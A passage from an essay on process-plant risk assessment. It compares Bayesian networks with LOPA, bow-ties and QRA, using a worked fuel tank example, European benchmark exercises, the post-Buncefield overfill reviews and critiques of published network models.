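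Ale, van Gulijk and colleagues (2014), in *Towards BBN based risk modelling of process plants*, argue that the primary causes of accidents lie in an organisation's culture, which shapes how people go about risky work. On this view, a list of individual human errors would miss the main cause, because people influence one another and change their behaviour as risky shortcuts succeed or fail. They started from CATS, a model of safety in commercial aviation, and set out to develop a real-time model for the oil and gas industry. They warn that aviation is easier to model because it has many common components and a constrained environment.

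If this view of accidents is right, a QRA based on equipment counts leaves out the most important variable, culture. It is easy to add culture to a Bayesian network diagram, but hard to fill in its conditional probability table.

### Learning from the plant's own record

The tank also shows what a network can add when evidence arrives. Suppose again that a test finds the trip dead, which in the LOPA raises the fire frequency to 0.001 a year. In the network, the failed test is now also evidence about maintenance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that maintenance is poor rises from 0.1 to

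0.055 × 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 0.55

and the probability of a missed alarm rises with it, from 0.1 to 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.325. Until someone repairs the trip, the fire frequency is 0.00325 a year, more than three times the LOPA team's figure. The site also has a reason to check the alarm, which nobody has tested. A successful test of the trip would change much less: the probability of poor maintenance would fall only from 0.1 to 0.095.

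Lee, Khakzad and colleagues (2022), in *An Approach to Update the Failure Rates of Safety Barriers*, tried this kind of learning with real records from a pressure relief valve at an ammonia plant. They started with an average failure rate of 4.35 per million hours, derived from an industry database. Records from three similar valves, none of which had failed, lowered the estimate only to 4.29. The valve's own maintenance record, also free of failures, lowered it to 2.97, about a third below the starting figure.

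If the valve is tested every four years, the original rate implies that it would fail to open on about 7% of demands, and the updated rate implies about 5%. The second estimate is better, but a LOPA team working in factors of ten would probably write 0.1 for both.

Severe accidents are too rare to learn from directly, so advocates propose learning from minor ones. Khakzad Rostami did this for the heated mixing tank at Bellwood, using four years of hypothetical incidents. The estimated probability of the worst fire rose by four orders of magnitude, although those incidents included no such fire. Villa and Cozzani modelled a fuel tank that lightning might set alight. Their network at first matched the event tree's analysis. Adding five years of invented operating data then raised the probability of a major fire more than a hundredfold, which is unsurprising because the data included two major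 fires. Neither exercise tested whether the revised probabilities predict accidents better than the original ones.

Engineers can also learn from evidence without a Bayesian network. Khakzad Rostami dates the use of Bayesian techniques in risk assessment to the late 1970s and cites several studies that used Bayes' rule to update fault trees and event trees. One chapter of the thesis does the same for a bow-tie of a sugar dust explosion, with formulas that revise the probabilities as air speed and conveyor speed change. So bow-ties are static because of how people normally use them. In a Bayesian network, one observation also revises every connected variable, as the failed trip test did for the alarm.

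### How strong the dependence has to be

The tank's result depends on how much worse the barriers are under poor maintenance. Suppose the alarm response fails with probability 0.09 when maintenance is good and 0.19 when it is poor, and the trip fails with probability 0.009 and 0.019, respectively. Poor maintenance still roughly doubles each failure probability, and the averages are again 0.1 and 0.01, but the probability that both fail is now 0.00109, only 9% above the figure for independent failures.

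| | No dependence | Strong dependence | Weak dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm missed (good / poor maintenance) | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.05 / 0.55 | 0.09 / 0.19 |
| Trip fails (good / poor maintenance) | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.005 / 0.055 | 0.009 / 0.019 |
| Both fail | 0.001 | 0.00325 | 0.00109 |
| Fire frequency, as a multiple of the target | 1 | 3.25 | 1.09 |
| Poor maintenance, after a failed trip test | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
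| Alarm missed, after a failed trip test | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.109 |

A short formula explains the difference. If q is the probability of poor maintenance, then

P(both fail) = (average for alarm × average for trip) + q(1 − q) × (rise for alarm) × (rise for trip)

where each "rise" is the failure probability under poor maintenance minus the one under good maintenance. In the strong case the second term is 0.09 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.00225. In the weak case both rises are a fifth as large, so the term is 25 times smaller, at 0.00009. With the weak figures, a LOPA team that ignored maintenance would lose almost nothing, because its answer is only good to about a factor of ten anyway.

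The older calculation needed two numbers for the barriers, and the network needs five. Critics object that nobody knows the extra three. One reply, from Khakzad Rostami, is that a network is better than a fault tree even when its tables contain only the 0s and 1s of the original gates, because analysts can still use it to work backward from an accident to its likely causes. That is true, but such a network cannot show that two barriers share a weakness.

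When specialists disagree, the thesis adds a variable for which expert to believe. It gives one expert a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4, and after a system failure the weights shift to 0.56 and 0.44. This is a neat way to record a disagreement, although someone also has to choose the initial weights. The thesis acknowledges that most of its approaches need a lot of good data, which is often hard to get, and that it concentrated on methods rather than numbers.

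The missing numbers for the tank would be hard to get from experience. In 1,000 tests of the trip, about 100 would fall in periods of poor maintenance. Of those 100, five or six would fail under the strong figures and two under the weak ones. A company that tested one trip a year would need 1,000 years to collect that evidence. With a hundred similar tanks it would need ten years, if it also recorded which sites had maintained their equipment badly.

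## The case that simple methods suit the decisions

A defender of LOPA can accept every figure in the tank example and still see no reason to build a network. The operating company only has to decide whether to fit a trip and, if so, how reliable to make it. Safety integrity levels are broad. The lowest covers failure probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01, and the next covers 0.01 down to 0.001. Since 0.004 and 0.006 fall in the same level, a calculation precise enough to distinguish them will not change what the company buys.

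The analysis also has to be simple enough for the people who do it and use its results. A team of plant staff and engineers may have only a few days to get through dozens of scenarios. Afterwards, maintenance staff test the trips and control-room staff respond to the alarms. All of them can check 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 on the spot, and object when a number does not match the plant they know. If a specialist builds a Bayesian network after the meeting, they have to trust most of it without being able to check it. On this view, a rough answer that staff understand and act on improves safety more than a precise one that only the modeller can explain.

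### A path that staff can follow

On the tank's bow-tie, a reader can start at "level gauge fails" and follow one line through the alarm and the trip to the overflow. Among the weaknesses of Bayesian networks, Næss and Hanea listed that redrawing a bow-tie as a network might hide this route from threat to consequence, because the same causal factor can appear in several branches and its arrows then run across them. Adding maintenance to the tank's network takes only two more arrows, but if staffing, training and the power supply each affect several barriers too, the reader no longer has a single line to follow.

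The warning came from a questionnaire and a workshop of four people, and nobody tested whether plant staff read bow-ties more easily than networks. The same review also credited networks with showing how barriers depend on one another. A company could show staff a bow-tie and run a network behind it, as DNV's blowout tool hid its network behind buttons. Staff could then follow a path through the diagram, but they still couldn't check the numbers.

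### Dependence by rule

When barriers could fail together, LOPA does not give credit to all of them. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls in the Application*, apply this rule to fuel tanks. Pearson worked for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, and Chambers for its laboratory. They treat two barriers as independent enough if a failure in one cannot cause a failure in the other. If a broken gauge starts the overfill, an alarm that relies on the same gauge gets no credit. A separate alarm is also doubtful if it depends on the person already watching the filling, or if it needs the same valve as the first alarm to stop the flow. The industry standard allows an exception when the shared part is much less likely to fail than the rest, but Chambers and Pearson think a company would struggle to prove this.

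Another rule stops teams from gaining credit by dividing one system into parts. Under the standard, a team cannot claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than 10 times per million hours (about once in 11 years). In Chambers and Pearson's example, a sensor fails 3.5 times per million hours, the logic unit 1.5 times and the valve 5 times. Each rate is below the limit, but they add up to 10, the lowest rate the team can claim for the whole system.

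A team that treated poor maintenance of the invented tank as a shared cause would count only the trip. Its estimate of the fire frequency would then be 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000 a year, which is more cautious than the network's 3.25 in 100,000.

| Treatment of alarm and trip | Fires per 100,000 years | Trip failure probability needed to meet the target |
|---|---|---|
| Both count, as if independent | 1 | 0.01 |
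| Network, weak dependence | 1.09 | 0.009 |
| Network, strong dependence | 3.25 | 0.003 |
| Only the trip counts | 10 | 0.001 |

(The last column assumes that poor maintenance would multiply a better trip's failure probability by the same factor.)

If dependence is strong, the network and the LOPA rule lead to the same grade of trip, which covers failure probabilities from 0.01 to 0.001, although the rule puts the trip at the strict end. Using the rule, the team would have reached the right grade without estimating three numbers that nobody has. If dependence is weak, the rule requires a trip about nine times more reliable than necessary, and the company would pay for the extra equipment and testing.

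The rule is hard to apply consistently to maintenance, however. Nearly all the barriers on a site share a maintenance department, so a team that applied the rule strictly would credit only one barrier per scenario, and few plants would meet their targets. A team that looked only for shared sensors, valves and people would give the tank's alarm and trip full credit, and would miss the dependence that had the largest effect in the network.

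### When companies go further

Companies that rely on simple methods do not use them for everything. Chastain and colleagues compare HAZOP and LOPA to a hammer, which is easy to use but not always the best tool. The four companies in their paper also use advanced methods, but these cost more, take longer and need more expertise, so each company has its own criteria for when to use them. This works only if HAZOP and LOPA reveal which cases are difficult, but a LOPA team can easily miss shared maintenance.

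When companies find LOPA too limited, they can also extend it. Marszal (2023), in *Expanding from LOPA to quantitative bow tie analysis*, traces its main limitations to analysing one cause and one consequence at a time. Suppose the tank could overfill because the gauge fails, someone opens the wrong valve, or a ship delivers more than expected, and each happens 0.1 times a year. If the same barriers apply, the row for each cause just meets the target of 1 in 100,000, but the tank burns three times as often as the target allows. Marszal acknowledges that teams commonly add up the rows to correct this.

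Barriers that reduce harm without preventing it are harder to handle. Suppose tank fires occur ten times per million years, and a foam system keeps nine out of ten small. A LOPA team that multiplied the fire frequency by 0.1 would record one fire per million years, as if the small fires did no damage. A quantitative bow-tie can show each outcome separately, with nine small fires and one large one per million years. Marszal's version handles several causes and consequences in one diagram, which is easier to explain to non-specialists than a LOPA table.

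Marszal's quantitative bow-tie is close to what academic authors already meant by a bow-tie, but engineers meet it as an extension of the LOPA and bow-ties they already use. The limitations Marszal sets out to fix do not include shared causes such as maintenance, so the method does not answer the main criticism of LOPA made by advocates of Bayesian networks.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

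Rough methods would be harder to justify if elaborate ones gave consistent answers. From 1998 to 2001, the European Union funded a project called ASSURANCE that tested whether they do. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams assessed the same ammonia store. The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and HSE. They all had the same documents, could ask the plant's staff questions, and could visit once.

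Six teams calculated probabilities, using fault trees, event trees or average failure rates, and the seventh counted barriers. None used a Bayesian network. Lauridsen and colleagues then compared the teams' figures for 11 accidents.

For some accidents, the highest estimate was more than 20,000 times the lowest. Much of the disagreement had mundane causes. For one pipeline, one team counted 10 metres of pipe while others counted nearly 1,000. Only some teams allowed for the hours when a pipe was not in use, and teams took different figures from the same data source. The organisers therefore gave every team the same pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated.

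| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, first round | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 600 |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues summarise the remaining differences between the estimates as factors of 10 to 100, except for the truck unloading arm. Their figures include other exceptions, such as the truck's tank, where the estimates moved further apart.

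The estimates for the truck arm show how adding detail to a model can add guesswork. One team divided the arm's failure into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Published data existed only for the first cause, so the team guessed the other three. The guesses made up most of the total, which was 2.1 in 1,000 a year. No other team's estimate was above 6 in a million, and those estimates differed by a factor of 40.

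The detailed estimate may still have been right. Trucks do drive off while connected, and teams that used only the published rate for a broken arm may have left that out. Nobody knew the true frequency. But dividing the event into parts without data for them made the result depend on one team's guesses, and filling in a conditional probability table without data does the same.

The teams agreed much better on how to rank the hazards. All of them identified the most important ones, and in the first round all six probabilistic teams rated the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely of the 11 accidents. That kind of agreement is enough for deciding which equipment to inspect first, but not for deciding how far from the plant to allow houses. One team calculated an average radius of 125 metres for the zone in which a person would face a yearly risk of death above 1 in 100,000, while another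 calculated 1,310 metres. Yet every team that calculated the risk to the surrounding population put it above the tolerable limit, partly because the organisers had invented a crowded neighbourhood to bring out differences.

ASSURANCE also suggests that a method can be too simple. The team that counted barriers ranked accidents involving the truck's tank among the most likely, because there were only one or two barriers, and those involving the ship unloading arm among the least likely, because there were four. Most of the other teams ranked the ship arm at or near the top. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that the number of barriers means little without a judgement of how good they are. LOPA includes that judgement, at least roughly, by rating each barrier in factors of ten.

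*Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) describes a later European test of whether people would agree more if they started from a finished analysis. Regulators from central and eastern Europe reviewed the data in an existing study of a Hungarian plant that handled sulphur dioxide and ethanol, and proposed changes. The organisers then recalculated the risk for each set of changes. The regulators' opinions varied no less than opinions had in the earlier exercises. The consultant behind the original study complained that no data source could support some of the frequencies the regulators preferred.

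People did not always argue about the numbers that had the largest effects. For the sulphur dioxide, the formula that converts a dose of gas into a chance of death mattered much more than most of the frequencies. The result was more sensitive to the time staff took to stop a leak than to other inputs, although that time attracted little discussion. Fabbri and colleagues conclude that the absolute risk figure is not necessarily the most important product of a QRA, because the work also teaches people how the plant operates and which parts are critical.

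Miller (2022), a retired safety engineer who spent years developing QRA models, goes further in *How I Became a Better Safety Engineer*, arguing from the same two exercises that engineers should stop predicting the risk of major accidents. Miller reads the exercises as showing errors of four orders of magnitude. This reading overstates the ASSURANCE result, since most of the differences shrank considerably once the teams agreed on basic facts about the plant.

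Miller's own experience is harder to dismiss. At a plant full of flammable gas, the water treatment building exploded, even though it lay outside the QRA's risk contours. Flammable liquid had entered through a failed separator and reached a heater that was not explosion-proof. The QRA had directed attention to the areas with the most equipment. A Bayesian network or a LOPA built from the same list of hazards would have missed the accident too.

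### LOPA after Buncefield

Simple methods have also produced errors, and the best evidence comes from tanks much like the invented one. In December 2005 a petrol tank at Buncefield, a fuel depot in England, overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour exploded. The investigators recommended an automatic system to prevent overfilling. UKOPA (2008), an association of British pipeline companies, describes this system as physically and electrically separate from the tank's gauge. A task group of industry and regulators proposed using LOPA to decide how reliable each system had to be.

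HSE then had its laboratory check 15 of the resulting studies, seven of them in detail. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, found that most needed significant improvement. The combined frequency of the causes of overfilling ranged from about once in 4,000 years to 12 times a year. With existing barriers included, the accident frequencies ranged from about 2 in 100 million to about 2 in 1,000 a year. That is a very wide range for the same kind of accident, but because the sites and fuels differed, it does not measure reproducibility as ASSURANCE did.

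Many of the errors came from treating dependent things as independent. One company counted the failure of its tank gauge as a cause of overfilling and then took credit for the same gauge's alarm. It also multiplied the risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for the fire alarm and emergency procedures. Neither factor belongs in a LOPA, and together they made the tank look ten times safer. Other studies counted low staffing twice, first to argue that few people would be nearby and again to argue that few would die.

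Teams also often copied failure probabilities from the standard's tables without showing that they suited the site. None of the 15 studies explained how the team had looked for causes. Only one tested how much its result depended on an assumption, and it tested a single variable. Chambers and colleagues comment that LOPA is harder to apply than it looks.

Better guidance did not solve the problem. In 2009 a joint industry and regulator group published *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which included more than 40 pages on using LOPA for tanks. Chambers and Pearson describe many of the same faults in the new studies that companies then submitted. Some teams claimed that staff would make a mistake only once in 1,000 attempts. Others took the probability of ignition from data on offshore blowouts, which have little bearing on a cloud of petrol vapour spreading across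 a depot. One engineer could not say where the company's human error figures came from, only that the company had always used them.

Despite these errors, 11 of the first 15 studies recommended a new or better system with a safety rating. Chambers and colleagues thought this a sensible outcome given the problems they had found. One company had calculated that it needed nothing more, but later decided to install a rated system. A defender of LOPA could argue that the decision was too coarse for such errors to change it.

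A less flattering explanation is that consultants knew which answer would satisfy the regulator, because the investigators had already told companies to fit high-integrity overfill protection. If almost any numbers would have led to the same decision, that decision is poor evidence that LOPA's numbers were good enough.

### Whether richer models would help

Disagreements over inputs mostly changed the results by more than the error a Bayesian network would correct. In the invented tank example, ignoring strong dependence made the tank look safer by a factor of 3.25. Wrongly crediting training and emergency procedures changed a real study's result by a factor of 10, and experienced teams working from shared assumptions often differed by more than that. A company with another week for its tank study would usually do better to check the sources of its numbers than to build a network.

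In ASSURANCE, more detailed models did not clearly bring teams' estimates closer together, though the comparison covers only six teams, too few to settle the question. Two teams used only average failure rates, while four built fault trees or event trees. After the recalculation, the two simpler estimates for the truck unloading arm differed by a factor of 12 and the four detailed ones by a factor of 14,000. For the pressurised tank, the simpler estimates differed by a factor of about 33 and the detailed ones by a factor of about 2.

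Modelling causes in more detail would also leave a QRA's calculations of physical consequences unchanged. As Næss and Hanea point out, a network models probabilities, so analysts must calculate consequences separately. When HSE (2022) compared predictions of gas dispersion with measurements, the concentrations predicted by one class of models varied by a factor of 10 to 100.

Bayesian networks can show uncertainty, as their advocates can point out, but only the uncertainty that the modeller has recognised. Lauridsen and colleagues recall an earlier exercise on system reliability in which each team's stated error range was much narrower than the differences between teams.

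The Buncefield reviews are better evidence for networks. In a well-built network the gauge is a single variable, with arrows to everything that depends on it, so a team would find it harder to count the gauge as both a cause and a barrier. Someone still has to draw the arrows, but doing so would make the team ask what depends on the gauge, which many LOPA teams failed to ask. A team could do this without filling in any probabilities.

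The strongest remaining use for the numbers is comparing a plant with itself from one week to the next, which neither the benchmarks nor the LOPA reviews tested. An error in the gauge's failure rate or the chance of ignition would affect both weeks equally and cancel out, but an error in the dependence figures would not. With the strong dependence figures, the tank is 121 times as likely to burn when maintenance is poor as when it is good. With the weak ones, it is about 4.5 times as likely. The site manager would need to know which is closer to the truth before deciding whether to stop filling.

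## The case that research has not delivered usable models

On the supply-side view of the gap between research and practice, operating companies rarely use Bayesian networks because researchers have rarely offered them good ones. A typical paper demonstrates a technique on one example, takes its probabilities from a few experts or a generic table, and stops before anyone uses the result. So a site manager who searched published networks for how strongly poor maintenance affects an alarm and a trip would usually not find the figures.

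Five works allow a small test of this view. They are a convenience sample of four papers published in the open-access journal PLOS ONE between 2023 and 2025 and an older doctoral thesis. Five works are too few to show how common any practice is. They may also be unrepresentative, since more than half of the articles Zerrouki and colleagues counted appeared in four specialist safety and reliability journals.

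### Five models and their numbers

*Process accident prediction using Bayesian network based on IT2Fs and Z-number* (Mirzaei Aliabadi, Abbassi and colleagues, 2024) models gas leaks from spherical tanks at an Iranian refinery. Twenty of the refinery's staff rated the likelihood of each failure in words, from "very low" to "very high", and said how confident they were. The researchers turned the ratings into probabilities with fuzzy arithmetic, which treats a word such as "low" as a range of numbers.

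The method multiplies each failure rating by a confidence weight below 1, so staff who were unsure about a component made it look more reliable. These weights cut the estimated probability of the worst outcome from about 4 in 100 million to 4 in 100 billion. A cautious analyst would normally treat doubt as a reason to assume more risk, but the researchers describe the lower figures as more realistic and more cautious.

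The network was also supposed to be updated from the plant's record. The paper's abstract refers to five years of recorded data, but the refinery's accident records were incomplete, so the researchers held a brainstorming session with experts and used hypothetical failures instead. For one sensor in the emergency shutdown system, the staff's ratings had implied a failure probability of about 1 in 860. In the hypothetical record, it failed 7 times out of 19. Updating the network with figures like these raised the probability of the worst outcome more than 30,000-fold in one version of the calculation. The researchers suggest that worn equipment partly explains the rise, but the rise came from the hypothetical failures.

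*Providing a comprehensive approach to oil well blowout risk assessment* (Satiarvand, Orak and colleagues, 2023) took most of its probabilities from a panel of five. Its network for wells at the Yaran field in Iran gave a blowout probability of 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴, which is too small for any drilling record to confirm. Khakzad Rostami's deepwater model had given a few in a million.

Most of the difference comes from the blowout preventer, the stack of valves that closes the well. The network gives it a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻²³. Multiplying that number by the probabilities of a kick and of the other three barriers failing gives exactly the paper's answer, so the model treats the barriers as independent. Advocates of Bayesian networks criticise LOPA for making the same assumption. The paper also contains errors of a kind that are more likely to go uncorrected when nobody has to act on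 the numbers. Its abstract gives the blowout figure as the figure for a kick, and the printed weights rank the panel's highest-scoring member third, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

In *Modeling the effect of emergency response on domino effects*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) modelled a coal gasification plant using more varied sources: 60 questionnaires, published failure rates, fire brigade response times from a Chinese city, and details of training and management at one company. They estimated that the chance of a fire spreading from a gasifier to a coal silo is 0.023 without emergency response and 0.002 with it. They concluded that the results confirmed the model's feasibility, but they did not compare the results with any real fire.

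One of Guo and colleagues' findings follows directly from their inputs. They report that passive barriers, which work without anyone switching them on, reduce the burned area from 47 to 26 square metres, a cut of 45%. They had entered an influence of 60% and an effectiveness of 75% at the start, and 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

Ma and Jiang (2025), in *An integrated analysis method for critical human factors and paths*, learned from 62 investigation reports on chemical storage accidents instead of relying on expert guesses. They coded each report for 14 human factors, such as inadequate supervision. They generally linked two factors if at least 60% of the reports that mentioned one also mentioned the other, and consulted two experts about which links made sense. At a 50% threshold, 38 of the 40 possible links would have qualified.

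The method has trouble with factors that appear in nearly every report. Nine of the ten sample cases printed in the paper involve a violation of procedures, so even a factor with no connection to violations would probably pass the 60% test. And since every case is an accident, the network cannot show how much any factor raises the chance of an accident. Ma and Jiang would have needed to include sites with the same weaknesses but no accident to estimate that. They acknowledge that their sample is small and that the investigators may have been biased, but they did not test the model on accidents outside the 62.

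Unnikrishnan's (2016) thesis, *Evaluation of Bayesian Networks for Risk Assessment of Major Hazards*, comes closest to comparing a model with real events. Unnikrishnan built networks for common oil and gas equipment, with starting probabilities from published literature and an adviser from Kuwait Oil Company. Unnikrishnan then entered conditions like those before two Indian accidents, at a gas pipeline in Andhra Pradesh and an oil storage tank in Jaipur. Both times the network gave a higher probability of an accident than under normal conditions. This is a weak test, because Unnikrishnan already knew which weaknesses to enter, and a network built to link such weaknesses to leaks was almost certain to show a higher probability.

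| Model | Source of probabilities | Operating company's part | Compared with observations? | Use reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues | 20 refinery staff, then hypothetical failures | Staff gave estimates | No | None |
| Satiarvand and colleagues | Panel of five, plus two values from an earlier paper | Industry experts on the panel | No | None |
| Guo and colleagues | Questionnaires, published values, fire brigade data | Details of one company | No | None |
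| Ma and Jiang | 62 accident reports | None named | Not with new accidents | None |
| Unnikrishnan | Published literature | One company adviser | With two accidents, in hindsight | Proposed for daily use |

The last column covers only what each work reports. Researchers usually publish before anyone has had time to adopt a model, so "none" doesn't prove that nobody used it later.

On the other points, the five works fit the supply-side view fairly well. Company staff took part in some of them, but mainly to provide estimates. Better examples exist outside this sample, such as Lee and colleagues' work with a relief valve's real maintenance record and the barrier study that Eni staff helped to write.

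### Why the testing stops early

If a network predicts one fire per 100,000 years for a tank, 1,000 such tanks would have only 0.1 fires on average in ten years. Even if the true rate were five times higher, the most likely result would still be no fires.

The rarity of tank fires only partly excuses the lack of validation, however, because the parts of a model are easier to check than its final answer. Alarms, sensors and fire crews face tests or real demands far more often than tanks catch fire. For instance, Guo and colleagues gave the firefighting stage a reliability of 0.13, and researchers could compare that figure with records of past industrial fires. Companies also use LOPA and QRA, even though nobody can verify the final figures those methods produce. The lack of validation therefore cannot fully explain why companies rarely use Bayesian networks.

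Research incentives probably matter as well. Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues looked for earlier studies that combined their two techniques for handling expert opinion, found only two, and presented a further combination as filling a gap. They consulted their experts between January and April 2023, whereas testing an existing model properly could take years of plant data. The model might then turn out to work no better than a LOPA, a result that is harder to present as an advance. An academic who needs publications therefore has good reason to choose a new combination over a test.

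The same pressure could explain why so many papers convert an existing fault tree or bow-tie. Zerrouki and colleagues note that this avoids the difficulty of building a network from scratch and filling in its conditional probability tables. But a straight conversion leaves out shared causes such as poor maintenance, and without them the network adds little to the original diagram. This account of incentives is an inference from what the papers present as new, and confirming it would take evidence from the researchers themselves.

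Defenders of the literature can reply that a method paper only has to show that a calculation works, which an invented example is enough to do, and that companies won't spend money on a calculation until someone has shown this. They can add that companies rarely release data, and that some, like the Iranian refinery, have no complete accident record to release.

This reply is convincing for the early papers, but less so for those published a decade or more after Khakzad's 2011 comparison of Bayesian networks with fault trees. By then, few people doubted that the calculation could be done. The open question was whether the probabilities were any good, and another demonstration with guessed inputs did little to answer it. A shortage of data also doesn't justify an abstract that describes hypothetical failures as recorded ones.

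### The same gap in medicine

Medical researchers have also published many Bayesian networks that few people use, and some researchers have tried to find out why. *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues, 2020) searched the main medical databases and found 3,810 papers. It kept the 123 from 2012 to 2018 that described a genuine network, or how to build or adopt one, and that aimed to help clinicians or patients make decisions. Two reviewers read each paper and filled in a standard questionnaire, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreements.

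The team looked at what decisions each network supported, how its developers built it, and whether it was likely to be useful. They defined a useful model as one that addresses a question that matters to clinicians, has a clear logic, and predicts acceptably well, including on data from another time or place. It also has an interface that suits its users and could change patient care.

Kyrimi and colleagues concluded that an accurate network is not necessarily a useful one. The field had no general process for developing the models, and papers presented them in ways that made them hard to understand and adopt. Evidence of use in practice was extremely limited. The team refers to the method's "obvious and widely accepted benefits", so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. But its review covered published papers, so it is better evidence of what the papers leave out than of why hospitals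 don't use the models.

Several of these causes carry over to process plants. An operating company can't rely on a network it can't reconstruct and check, and the Yaran paper shows how easily errors get through. Both fields also lack some of the numbers a network needs. *Dynamic Bayesian networks for prediction of health status and treatment effect* relied on a medical expert to "guesstimate" some of the tables in its leukaemia model because detailed clinical data did not exist. The models can also be hard to use. Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues concede that some practitioners may struggle with their fuzzy logic, and suggest developing software with tutorials.

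Competition from other methods may also matter in both fields. *Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (2020), a related review, found that most research went into four groups of conditions that already receive a lot of money and attention. It raises the possibility that the networks go unnoticed among the other solutions. Researchers in process safety have likewise built networks for fuel tanks, where companies already have a LOPA.

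Medical networks are easier to validate than plant models. Hospitals treat many patients with the same disease and often learn the outcome within days or months, so researchers can test predictions on patients the model has never seen. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* calls for prospective studies in which clinicians would use a network and researchers would measure its effect. No plant could run an equivalent trial on major fires. Yet medical networks have seldom reached clinics, which suggests that plant models might go unused even if someone found a way to validate them.

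Plants also differ more than patients do. Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues say they used expert judgement partly because failure probabilities depend on local conditions, which no database can fully cover. A sepsis model that works in one hospital has a reasonable chance of working in another after some checking, but a tank model would need many new numbers at every site, so its developer could spread the cost over fewer users.

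The sepsis researchers also worry about how high a probability should be before staff act on it and whether the system would produce too many alerts. Both concerns would apply to a live network in a control room, but they hardly matter for a safety study that a team completes once and revises every few years.

In medicine, too, developers have delivered usable tools. Some hospitals have commercial software that applies Bayes' rule, though not necessarily a Bayesian network, to calculate each patient's drug dose. In an international survey by Alghanem and colleagues, *Awareness, use, attitudes, and implementation challenges of Bayesian dose prediction software*, most clinicians knew of such software and generally thought well of it, but few used it for much beyond certain antibiotics. The obstacles they cited were cost, lack of institutional support, poor links with electronic health records,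 and the need for specialist training. An operating company with a finished, well-tested Bayesian network could face most of the same obstacles.

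## Cost, expertise and data

In 2013, DNV's staff named cost and specialist training among the obstacles to Bayesian networks. The same two obstacles put clinicians off dosing software. Process plants also lack data. Of the three problems, expertise looks the easiest to overcome, and language models are starting to reduce the cost of drafting a network. The shortage of data has eased least, because many of the figures a network needs have never been collected.

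### How many numbers a table needs

Much of the extra work in a network goes into its conditional probability tables. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, give the formula for the size of one table:

numbers needed = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ) × (c − 1)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the numbers of states of the n parents, and c is the number of states of the variable itself. The product in brackets is the number of lines in the table. The entries in each line must add up to 1, so the last entry follows from the others.

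Suppose the response to the tank's alarm depends on maintenance, staffing, training, fatigue and how busy the control room is. If each condition is either good or bad, and staff either respond or don't, the table needs 2⁵ = 32 numbers, whereas the LOPA for the whole tank needed four. If each condition is good, fair or poor, and the response is prompt, late or missing, the table needs 3⁵ × 2 = 486. At five minutes of discussion per number, the first table would take a panel under three hours and the second a full working week.

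Some large tables take little effort to fill. The table for the tank's spill follows from logic alone, and DNV filled tables for a carbon dioxide pipeline by running its consequence software over a wide range of conditions. Tables for people and organisations take much more effort because no physical model can calculate them, and these are the variables that advocates most want to add.

Modellers can shorten such a table with a simplified rule, noisy-OR. They estimate how likely each cause is to produce the effect by itself, and combine the causes that are present:

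P(missed) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

If poor maintenance alone makes staff miss the alarm with probability 0.5, and short staffing alone with probability 0.2, the probability with both is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Five causes need only five numbers, but this table would need a sixth, the "leak", to cover all other causes, because staff miss some alarms even when none of the five is present. Noisy-MAX, an extension for variables with more than two states, would cut the 486 numbers to 22, including the leak.

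In return, the modeller has to assume that each cause acts separately. A full crew may cope with frequent false alarms, and one person may cope with a quiet shift, but one person facing frequent false alarms may miss nearly every real alarm. Noisy-OR would still give 0.6. Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues (2026) warn in *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* that the rule can fit badly when causes interact, or when a variable has no natural "absent" state. Somebody also has to explain the assumption to the plant team, which wouldn't be necessary for a LOPA.

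Drury and colleagues measured how much accuracy such shortcuts lose. They used a published network of heart disease, whose developers had about 205,000 Spanish health records to learn from. Its table for anxiety has four parents and 24 lines. For each shortcut, Drury and colleagues searched for the version that came closest to the full table. Dividing their total errors by 24 gives the average error per line:

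| Shortcut | Numbers needed | Average error in a probability |
|---|---|---|
| None (full table) | 24 | 0 |
| Let groups of parents act separately | 14 | 0.015 |
| Drop one parent | 12 | 0.027 |
| Let each parent act separately | 9 | 0.023 |
| Merge two parents into one first | 8 | 0.021 |
| Merge all parents into one | 2 | 0.053 |

Noisy-OR is a stricter version of the assumption that each parent acts separately. The errors are best cases, because Drury and colleagues already knew the right answers and tuned each shortcut to match them. An error of 0.02 hardly matters for an alarm that staff miss half the time, but it is twice the probability that the tank's trip fails.

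The choice of shortcut also affects the result. Perkusich and colleagues used each of two established methods to fill in the probability tables of two networks, which helped a software organisation choose product features and screen designs. In one method, experts judge a few combinations of parent states and give each parent a weight, and a formula fills in the rest. In the other, the states are positions on a scale, and the modeller chooses weights and a spread. Both methods gave high rankings to the options that staff had chosen.

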